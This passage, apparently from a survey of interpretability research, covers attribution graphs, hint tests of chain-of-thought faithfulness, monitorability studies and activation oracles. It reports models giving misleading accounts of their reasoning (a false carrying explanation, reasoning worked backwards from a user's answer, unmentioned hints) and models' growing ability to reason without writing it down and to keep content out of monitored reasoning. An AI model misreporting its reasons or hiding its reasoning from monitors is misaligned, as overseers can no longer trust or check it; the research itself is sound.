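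The traced location also varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tracing on 17 models. In GPT and Llama models, early MLPs mattered most. In Qwen models, restoring early attention layers had a large effect, but blocking the same layers changed little. Choe and colleagues attribute this disagreement to the blocking method, and a cruder method that sets outputs to zero did show a contribution from attention. Redundancy would explain the disagreement equally well, because restoring a layer can reveal a redundant contribution that blocking it can miss.

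### Facts assembled from several parts

A model doesn't need to keep "Kampala" in one place if several components each make that word a little more likely. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found this arrangement in Pythia-2.8B. Because the residual stream is a sum, they could calculate how much each attention head adds directly to the logit of any token, and which words in the prompt that contribution comes from. For prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", they found four kinds of contribution:

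- **Subject heads** read "Colosseum" and raise words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- **Relation heads** read "country" and raise the names of many countries, whatever the subject is.
- **Mixed heads** do both.
- **MLPs** raise many words that fit the relation.

A single contribution often favours the wrong word. The table uses invented figures to show how two contributions might add up for the capital of Uganda.

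| Token | Added by heads that read "Uganda" | Added by heads that read "capital" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kampala | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| shilling | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Nairobi | 0 | 4 | 4 |

One group of heads reads "Uganda" and another reads "capital". Neither group ranks "Kampala" first on its own, but their combined output does. With "Nairobi" as the foil, only the heads that read "Uganda" favour "Kampala", and with "shilling" as the foil, only the heads that read "capital" do. An investigator who tries only one of these foils will therefore find half of the mechanism.

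Subject heads can also promote irrelevant answers. Given the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them promotes "basketball", although the answer should be a country. Chughtai and colleagues used short, hand-written prompts and mostly measured direct effects on the output, a method that misses heads that act through later components. They found similar heads in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other sizes of Pythia.

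*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) treats additive recall as the current account of how models recall facts. It also reports that the range of answers a relation allows predicts how concentrated the relevant information is in individual attention heads. For some facts, there may be no single head worth naming in an evidence record.

### Building a copy that people can read

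Attention heads and MLPs are large components that each do many jobs. An MLP's neurons are much smaller, but most still respond to several unrelated things, probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore train a transcoder, an additional network that predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It has far more units than the MLP, but only a few are active at a time. Many respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas. Researchers call these units features and label each one by reading the texts that activate it most.

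Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders at the company Anthropic. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If *a*ₖ is the list of feature activations in layer *k*, the copy of the MLP output in layer *n* is

*ŷ*ₙ = *D*₁ₙ*a*₁ + *D*₂ₙ*a*₂ + … + *D*ₙₙ*a*ₙ,

where the weights *D*ₖₙ determine what the features of layer *k* write to layer *n*. Training minimises the squared difference between this copy and the real output, plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at an average token.

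The researchers then build an attribution graph for one prompt and one output token:

1. Replace every MLP with the transcoder. The result is the replacement model.
2. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights. Hold these fixed in the replacement model, along with the scaling factors that normalise the activations.
3. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP output, add the difference as an error node. Error nodes have no label and no inputs.
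4. Draw an edge from each active feature, input token and error node to the later features and output tokens it affects. The strength of an edge from a feature is the feature's activation times the weight of the connection. With attention fixed, these effects are linear, so the edges that enter a feature add up exactly to its input.
5. Prune the graph by removing the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
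6. Group features with similar roles by hand. All the features that respond to Texas might go into one box.
7. Change some of these features in the original model, and check whether the effects match the graph.

Suppose a Texas feature receives an input of 3 from a Dallas feature (activation 6, weight 0.5), 1 from a feature for states (activation 2, weight 0.5) and 1 from an error node. Its total input is 5, and the fifth that comes from the error node is unexplained.

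### How much of the model the copy captures

The error nodes make the copy's output identical to the original's on the chosen prompt. This match is not evidence that the copy is faithful to the original, because the error nodes would produce it even if the transcoder were badly trained.

A fairer test leaves out the error nodes and does not freeze attention. With the largest transcoder for a small 18-layer research model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test included only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match would presumably be better on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the figure without mentioning the restriction on tokens.

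Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness is the share of node inputs, weighted by each node's importance, that comes from features or the prompt. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that can be traced all the way back to the prompt. Suppose a chain of three steps leads from a word to the answer, and each step gets 20% of its input from an error node. Completeness is then 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51.

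On one example prompt from Ameisen and colleagues, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With transcoders that write only to their own layer, they were 0.78 and 0.37, probably because these transcoders produce longer chains, which have more places for errors to enter. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) improves the transcoder by letting layers share a budget of active features, so that more features can be active in the layers where they are needed. Over 100 prompts, this raised completeness from 0.894 to 0.902 and the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617, so more than a third of the influence on the answer still starts at an error node.

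Tracing can work much less well on unusual prompts. When a user sent Haiku a request for malware with deliberately garbled spelling, the model refused. Almost all the nodes at the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

Pruning leaves out more, typically removing nine in ten nodes and all but about one in 500 edges. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, and the graph pruned at the default setting had 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. The diagrams in papers are simpler still, because researchers choose which groups of features to show. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how much of the answer these diagrams explain, and they found no automatic way of grouping features that worked well enough. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed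 an automatic method to reduce the manual work.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. It might also have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

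The graph contains an indirect and a direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". In the indirect route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate features that promote the names of capitals. The "Texas" and capital-name features together activate features that promote "Austin". The direct route connects "Dallas" features to "Austin" without these intermediate steps. Lindsey and colleagues chose the feature groups and labels before altering the features in the original model.

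| Change in the original model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the "Dallas" features | The "Texas" features weaken, and the model names other state capitals. |
| Suppress the "capital" features | The features that promote capitals weaken, but the "Texas" features hardly change. |
| Suppress the features that promote capitals | The model writes something that is not a capital. |
| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | The model answers "Sacramento". |

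The California features came from a second prompt, which asked about the state containing Oakland. Swapping them in provides the best evidence for the two-step route. If the model used only the association between Dallas and Austin, changing the intermediate state should not make it answer with the capital of California.

The swap does not show how much of the original answer came from each route, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate the California features, and a strong enough signal could override the direct association. Some swaps with places that are not US states needed an even stronger signal. The changes in the model's answer are better evidence than the weakening of "Texas" in the first row. The researchers held attention fixed in these experiments too, so suppressing a feature weakens the features it feeds directly almost by definition.

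The direct connection could make the model harder to correct. If Texas moved its capital to Houston and an engineer edited only that fact, the direct connection from Dallas might still make "Austin" a more likely answer. This may be one reason editing methods often fail to update related facts.

Ameisen and colleagues also compared graphs with interventions more systematically, by removing features one at a time on 20 prompts and measuring the effect on other features. The measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs. In another test, they disturbed the copy and the original in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes still had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (identical directions would give 1). The differences grew considerably over further layers, so long chains in a graph are less reliable than short ones.

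Some of the mismatch comes from the design of the transcoder. With transcoders that write only to their own layer, "Copenhagen" features activated a "Denmark" feature on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", and the two then reinforced each other through several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merges such repetitions into features in the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read but hides this loop. If the original model contains the loop, the simpler graph misrepresents how the model reaches "Denmark".

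### Why a familiar name can produce a false claim

Attribution graphs can also explain why a model makes a claim when it should have said it didn't know. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, and it answered "Basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, a name it did not know, it replied that it could find no record of such a sports figure.

The graphs suggest that the model declines to answer by default. A group of "can't answer" features receives input from features that are active in any conversation with a user. Unfamiliar names add to this input. Features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, which lets the model answer. When the researchers activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about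 Jordan, Haiku sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical".

This mechanism can fail when the model has learned a name but not the answer to the question. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Some known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the known-entity features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. It also declined when asked about a less famous researcher, Josh Batson.

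An evidence record for the claim about Karpathy would therefore contain no supporting source, but it could include the finding that recognising the name prevented the model from declining to answer, which the intervention confirms. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model then guessed a famous paper from Karpathy's field, but they did not trace that choice in the same detail.

The account of the mechanism is also incomplete. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. Standard graphs show only active features, so they would have missed the role of the "can't answer" features, which matter in the question about Jordan because they are mostly inactive. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

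Lindsey and colleagues estimate that, in their own judgement, their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes. Someone making an evidence record starts from a particular claim, so they should expect the method to fail more often than it works.

### Tracing attention

One common reason for failure is that the graphs hold attention fixed, so they cannot explain why a head reads from one position rather than another, which is the main question for some claims. In one example, Haiku answers "B" when asked whether World War II ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The graph shows that the answer comes from the letter "B" in the prompt, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

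Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. How much a head reads from a position depends on a score that compares the activation *q* at the reading position with the activation *k* at the other one. Each activation is roughly a sum of features, so the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

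score = *q* · *Wk* ≈ Σ *q*ᵢ · *Wk*ⱼ,

where *W* holds the head's weights, and *q*ᵢ and *k*ⱼ are the contributions of single features. Researchers can then list the pairs with the largest terms.

For the question about the war, a feature for correct answers was active at "1945" and caused the relevant attention heads to attend there. Suppressing this feature and activating it at other options changed the model's choice. Kamath and colleagues could not fully explain how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the information from the question.

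The researchers also studied how Haiku judges a claim that a user makes. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One set of attention heads reads from "banana" when the colour fits, and another set does so when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of a banana and compares it with the colour in the question. If models check other facts in this way, the steps that lead from "Is Kampala the capital of Uganda?" to "Yes" may differ from those that produce "Kampala", in which case a record of one answer would not explain the other.

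To include attention, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation from a few features but do not approximate the computation that produced it. Effects that pass through an MLP are then no longer linear, so an edge may describe only the effect of a small change around the exact prompt.

Other groups are working on the same problem. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the comparison that each attention head makes into a few interpretable components. In 2026, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, added a tool from the group OpenMOSS that includes attention in its graphs.

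### Replications on open models

Anthropic has released software that makes attribution graphs for open models, and users of Neuronpedia had generated more than 7,000 of them by August 2025. That month, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode reviewed the results in *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*. They report that Gemma-2-2B, a much weaker model than Haiku, also activates "Texas" features on the way from Dallas to Austin. The model has direct connections between the two cities as well.

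A replication by Goodfire raised more doubts. The company studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next number should be greater than 11. Some features promoted larger numbers, as the task requires. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which does not help here. The result also differed from an earlier analysis of the same behaviour that did not use a transcoder. Goodfire sees this as a hint that sparse copies may divide a computation into different parts than the original does.

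Making the copy takes much more computation than using it. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on one H100 chip would take about 210 hours for a model with 2 billion weights and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. *CLT-Forge* (2026) offers software for training cross-layer transcoders at scale, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies simpler transcoders to a Gemma model that also processes images. Lindsey and colleagues say a trained researcher usually understands the overall picture in a graph within one or two hours, not counting the interventions.

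It may be possible to trace answers without building a copy of the model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders, and traced answers directly through them. A graph of neurons doesn't need error nodes to account for differences between a copy and the model. Labelling the nodes may be harder, since Ameisen and colleagues found neurons less interpretable than transcoder features.

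### What an attribution graph leaves out

An attribution graph resembles the trace that MYCIN printed when a physician typed WHY. MYCIN printed the rule it had applied, whereas the graph shows a route through a simplified copy of the model for a single prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare the graph to an execution trace, the log of one run of a program. It can show how the model got from Dallas to Austin on one occasion, but not how the model stores facts about capitals in general. A question about Oakland needs its own graph, and a reworded question about Dallas may need one too.

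The graph also does not explain why training produced the route. The direct connection from Dallas to Austin might come from thousands of pages that mention both cities, or from a few quizzes that contain almost the same question. The joint post suggests using influence functions to find the training documents behind a feature or an edge. Researchers have mostly used these functions to explain whole outputs. Such a record would connect training documents to the model's internal steps, but it would combine the errors of both methods.

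A graph also cannot establish that a claim is true. Suppose someone trains a model on documents that list Entebbe as the capital of Uganda. The graph might then show "Uganda" and "capital" features activating features that promote "Entebbe", and every intervention might confirm this pathway. Someone would find the mistake only by comparing the answer with a reliable source outside the model.

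## Asking the model for its reasons

Anyone can ask a model "How did you get that?" and have a reply in seconds, while tracing its internal steps takes its weights, special software and hours of an expert's time. The reply usually sounds sensible, but it is hard to tell whether it describes the model's computation. One factor is whether the model wrote its reasons before or after the answer.

### Reasons written before and after the answer

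A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before it writes the next one. It can get around this limit by writing down intermediate results, because every token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Developers therefore train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. This working, called a chain of thought, can be part of the computation.

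An explanation that comes after the answer cannot have influenced it. The explanation could still be accurate, since attention heads can read the activations from earlier tokens, and those may contain traces of how the model reached its answer. But ordinary training mostly teaches a model to write the kind of explanation that people write, and does little to make it use those traces.

Reasoning written before the answer does not always affect it either. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of the country where the Nile leaves Lake Victoria. The model writes "The Nile leaves the lake in Uganda" and then "Kampala". To test whether the answer depended on that sentence, we can change "Uganda" to "Kenya" and have the model continue from there. The answer depended on the sentence if it changes to "Nairobi", but not if it stays "Kampala". Lanham and colleagues ran tests of this kind in *Measuring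 Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. The written reasoning strongly affected models' answers in some tasks and had little effect in others.

Even when an answer depends on a written step, the model may not have produced that step the way it appears to have. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved the cosine of a large number, which the model cannot calculate, and told it that the user's answer was 4. Haiku wrote down a value for the cosine that leads to 4, and the attribution graph indicated that it had found this value by working backwards from the user's answer. The reasoning came before the answer and each line followed from the one above, but the model had never calculated the cosine.

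### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

The best-known example of a model giving a false explanation after its answer involves simple addition. In the attribution graph for "36+59=", Haiku reaches 95 by two parallel routes, neither of which carries a 1. In the approximate route, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. The other route handles only the last digits, so a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95.

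An intervention on the original model supports the last-digit route. The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active when Haiku completes the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The publication year is 1995, which is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, Haiku wrote 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word and, after it answered, asked how it got the result. Haiku replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. A graph for this longer prompt showed the same features behind "95" as before. The researchers think the model learned to explain addition from texts that describe the school method, but learned to add by a different process, using whatever method training happened to build into its weights.

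This result comes from one sum by one model, and an error node in the graph could in principle hide a carrying step. The explanation is partly right, since Haiku does combine the 6 and the 9. A teacher who asks a pupil "How did you get that?" often wants a justification, and the school method is a good one, even though it doesn't describe how the model found the answer. The result doesn't apply to a model that writes out the carrying before it answers, because that model can read the 1 it has written.

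### Explaining an answer the model already has

Developers often give a model a question together with the correct answer and ask for the reasoning, which they then use as training text. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?* (2026) tests such rationales on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two collections of questions that require several facts and for which people had recorded the correct chain of reasoning. The rationales often failed to match that chain, even when the model could answer the question without help. They left out key facts, followed a wrong reasoning path or added unnecessary steps. Supplying the relevant passages helped a lot on HotpotQA but less, and less consistently, on MuSiQue.

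Comparing a rationale with reference reasoning measures support, meaning whether the rationale is a good argument for the answer. If a model found the answer by a shortcut, a rationale that described the shortcut would have high fidelity but fail this test. The result does show that a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the model can give a correct argument for it. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* adds that a model that is given the answer may invent a convincing justification for it. The paper proposes guiding the reasoning with a skeleton, which reduced the influence of the known answer in open-ended tasks.

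Asking a model which words in a text led to its decision has similar problems. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) compared the words that models named with those that attribution methods selected. The words the models named agreed better with the words people had marked, but were generally less faithful to how the model made its decision.

In *FaithLM*, Chuang, Wang and colleagues propose testing a model's prose explanation by contradicting it. If a model says it chose Kampala because Uganda's parliament meets there, the test is to tell it that the parliament meets elsewhere and see whether its answer changes. If the answer stays the same, there is good reason to doubt the explanation. A changed answer is weaker evidence for the explanation, because the contradiction is new information, and the model may respond to it even if it hadn't used the parliament's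 location the first time.

### The hint test

Researchers usually don't know a model's true reasons, so they have nothing to compare its account with. The hint test gets around this by planting a reason:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and note the model's answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that favours a different option, such as "I think the answer is Entebbe".
3. If the model switches to that option, check whether its reasoning mentions the cue.

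Some answers would have changed without the cue, and switches to options nobody suggested help estimate how many. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each. With the cue, 40 answers switch to the suggested option and 8 switch to one of the two others. That is about 4 chance switches per option, so the cue probably caused about 36 of the 40. If the model mentions the cue in 9 cases, that is about a quarter of the number of switches the cue probably caused.

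Turpin and colleagues made the test well known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. For one cue, they rearranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always (A), and the models then favoured (A) on new questions too. For another, the user suggested an answer, which lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy over 13 tasks by about 36 percentage points when the prompt contained no worked examples. The models' explanations almost never mentioned either cue and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong option.

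Those models had no special training in reasoning. Two years later, researchers at Anthropic repeated the test on models that had such training, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rate at first, but the rate soon levelled off.

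A chain of thought that doesn't mention a cue is therefore poor evidence that the cue had no effect. The test shows that the reasoning is incomplete, not that the rest of it is false. It also only penalizes a model for failing to mention a cue that had an effect, so a model that always said it had used the cue, even when it hadn't, would get a perfect score.

### When a task needs written steps

The strongest reply to these results is that the cues were too easy to use. Copying a suggested answer takes no working out, so the model doesn't need to write about it. If a task is too hard to do in a single pass through the layers, the model has to put its intermediate results into the text, where people can read them. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind make this argument in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They distinguish text that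 justifies an answer from text that computes it, and expect only the second kind to be informative.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found support for this when it reran the hint test with cues that were difficult to decode (*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, 2025). The models then almost always revealed in their reasoning that they were using the cue. This is compatible with the Anthropic study's finding that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, because a hint like "the answer is C" is just as easy to copy when the question is harder.

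A model's written reasoning is most useful to people who monitor models for misbehaviour. They need only enough of the plan to appear in the text for them to detect it, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than reading actions and outputs alone. Written reasoning is less useful as an evidence record for a factual claim. A model can name Kampala as Uganda's capital without writing any steps first, so any steps it does write may play no part in producing the answer.

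What counts as a hard task is also changing. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published tests of models not yet released. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One of these properties is a model's need to write down its working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and did so without written working. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, but the difference is large.

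OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines the causes. Models that predict text better after their first stage of training are better at reasoning without writing it down, and some changes to the architecture improve this ability too. Since developers want better predictions for other reasons, this ability is likely to keep growing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make models better at controlling what their reasoning contains. The institute also tested this control by telling models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that recent models do this better than older ones, though they still struggle to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Nobody knows how often models do it without being told to.

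The chain of thought can still be useful as a record. If a model writes down an intermediate result, one can edit it and see whether the answer changes to match. But the claim that a problem was too hard for the model to solve without the text now needs a test on that particular model. An obvious test is to ask the question again and forbid any written steps. If the model still gets it right, the steps were not necessary, though it may have used them the first time.

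### Training models to name what influenced them

If models don't learn to report their reasons from ordinary training, developers could train them to do so directly, but it is hard to find correct reports to train on. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, determine the correct report by removing information from the prompt. They ask a question with a suggested answer and require the model to end its reply with a line naming the information it relied on, or "none". Then they ask the same question four times without the suggestion.

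- If the model gave the suggested answer, and at most one of the four new answers agrees with it, the suggestion was influential.
- If the model gave a different answer, or at least three of the four agree with the suggestion anyway, the suggestion was not influential.
- If two of the four agree, they leave the case out.

Suppose a user suggests Entebbe as the capital of Uganda, and the model answers "Entebbe". If the model answers "Kampala" all four times without the suggestion, the correct line names the user. If the user had suggested Kampala, the correct line would be "none", because the model would have given that answer anyway. A correct line lets the user tell whether the model independently confirmed what they thought or only repeated it.

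Zhou and colleagues count both kinds of error. Their score is

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions that the model names + share of the others that it does not name).

A model that always names the user scores 0.50, and so does a model that never names the user. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them named the user in only 1% to 31% of the cases where the suggestion had decided the answer. GPT-5 mini named the user in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference, so a reader can learn very little from its line. GPT-5.5 named the user in 55% of the first kind of case and 23% of the second, so its score was (0.55 + 0.77) / 2 = 0.66.

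Before any training, Qwen3-8B mentioned almost none of the suggestions that influenced its answers. This is hard to reconcile with Sutradhar and Roger's earlier finding that the same model almost always named the prompt as its source when it repeated a false fact from it. Those false facts contradicted what the model had learned, whereas suggestions probably have the most influence when the model is uncertain. In that case, an answer taken from the prompt may be harder to distinguish from one the model remembers. The two studies also asked for the source in different ways.

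To train a model with CREDIT, Zhou and colleagues collect the model's own replies, correct only the last line according to the removal test, and fine-tune the model on the corrected replies. The examples cover users' suggestions, retrieved passages, the output of software tools and answers from another AI. The table shows balanced accuracy on users' suggestions in the test set.

| Model | All answers, before | All answers, after | Answers that agree with the user, before | Answers that agree with the user, after |
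|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The last two columns are the better evidence. A rule that names the user whenever the answer matches the suggestion scores 0.76 to 0.89 over all answers without any knowledge of the model. It scores exactly 0.50 among answers that agree with the user, so the trained models must have learned something more there. They did not learn it from the format of the line, because training on randomly shuffled labels left Qwen3-8B at 0.50. Explaining the criterion in the prompt raised the untrained model only to 0.51.

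Zhou and colleagues also tried putting the acknowledgement into the chain of thought, as earlier work had done. The reasoning then identified influential suggestions fairly well, with a score of 0.74, but the final line still scored 0.50. In its reasoning, the model would write that the user's suggestion was shaping its answer, and then it would tell the user that it had relied on nothing. CREDIT causes a milder version of this problem. In 26% of the replies whose reasoning included a draft of the last line, the final version contradicted the draft, up from 2% before training.

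The skill transfers only partly to other kinds of information. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on users' suggestions alone, its score on tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53, because it had learned to name either the user or nothing. With all four kinds in the training data, it reached 0.84. The model also improved from 0.51 to 0.75 on answers hidden in a question's metadata, which it had never trained on. Its score stayed at about 0.63 on notes in the system prompt, where companies put instructions that users can't see.

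Prompts with two conflicting sources were also difficult. The trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.75 on these, up from 0.64. But when another AI's answer was the decisive influence, the two Qwen models named it in only 8% to 9% of cases.

The label "none" can be correct even when a source affected the answer. If a user's suggestion raises the probability of "Kampala" from 80% to 99%, removing it will rarely change the answer, so the correct label is "none". A document can get the same label even if an edited version would override the model's memory. A correct last line also doesn't show that the model observed its own computation. The model might estimate whether it knows the answer and name the user if it thinks it doesn't. CREDIT did better than asking the untrained model whether it knew, but both kinds of error were more common where the model's knowledge was shaky, as one would expect from such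 an estimate. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the model introspects, and they recommend running it again without each source when the stakes are high.

### Training a copy of the model to explain it

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can explain itself better than another model can. In one experiment, the researchers added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions. They trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict whether the original model's answer would change without the hint and, if so, to what. In another, the copy had to predict whether the original model's answer would change, and to what, when they patched activations between prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". The table shows how often each explainer got both predictions right.

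| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Removing the hint | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 9% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83% | 64% |

The untrained model is a poor baseline for the hints. The researchers had chosen questions so that about half showed no change, and the model predicted a change in fewer than one case in ten, so it should have scored far above 9%. It may have lost many points by not following the required format. Llama, which had the same training, is the fairer comparison, and Qwen beat it by 25 points.

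Li and colleagues attribute the lead to privileged access, meaning that a model can draw on its own internals in a way that others cannot. The hint results may have a simpler explanation. A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without a hint by answering the question itself, since it would get the same questions right and make the same mistakes. Llama can't rely on its own answers in this way because it is a different model. The copy could therefore simulate Qwen well without any access to how the hint worked. It also isn't strictly explaining itself, because its explanations are about the original Qwen and training has changed the copy's weights.

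Another of their experiments suggests that an explainer's similarity to the model it describes matters more than whether it is the same model. In describing features of Llama-3.1-8B, the earlier Llama-3-8B scored 77 points out of 100, and a trained copy of the model itself scored 76. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64, which rose to 74 when the researchers first trained a conversion between the two models' activations. A close relative may therefore explain a model about as well as the model itself can, so developers could leave the original unchanged and train a separate explainer.

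## Translating activations into sentences

Some explainers take a model's activations as input and describe them in ordinary sentences. These descriptions are as easy to read as the model's own account of its reasons, but they don't depend on what the model writes about itself. A description might show that a model had selected "Kampala" as its answer before it processed the passage it later cited.

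### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start from a copy of the model they want to study. They give the copy a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where each question mark holds the place of one activation. After the copy's second layer, they add the activation *v* to the copy's own activation *h* at that position:

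*h*′ = *h* + |*h*| × *v* / |*v*|,

where |*h*| is the length of *h*. The scaling makes the added part exactly as long as *h*, so activations from different layers all arrive at the same strength.

Training requires questions with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples of three kinds:

- Questions about a model's instructions. If the instructions tell the model to talk like a pirate, the oracle has to describe its tone.
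- Yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive.
- Requests to predict up to 20 tokens that come just before or after the ones whose activations the oracle receives.

They then tested the oracles on a set of Gemma models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, they trained models on facts about invented people and gave them a prompt containing only a person's name. Oracles for the open models named the right favourite food, sport or other attribute about 14% of the time. The models got over 80% right when asked directly, so the oracles recovered some facts that were not in the prompt but missed most of them.

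Oracles also guess when they have little information, because they were not trained to express doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight of the ten agree. On the secret words, this raised accuracy from 47% to 94% but left an answer for only a fifth of the items. However, consistent answers can still be wrong. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026), an oracle asked to predict a model's answers to arithmetic problems gave "10" and "12" for every problem, including one whose answer was −8369.

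### Reading the activations or guessing the text

Suppose an oracle receives the activations for "The capital of Uganda is" and answers that the model is about to write "Kampala". It may have found the answer in the activations, or it may have recovered the words of the prompt (called text inversion) and answered the question itself, since it is a copy of a model that can name the capital. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that an ordinary model given only the input text matched or beat the methods that read activations on several standard tests. High scores on those tests are therefore not evidence that a method reads anything beyond the prompt.

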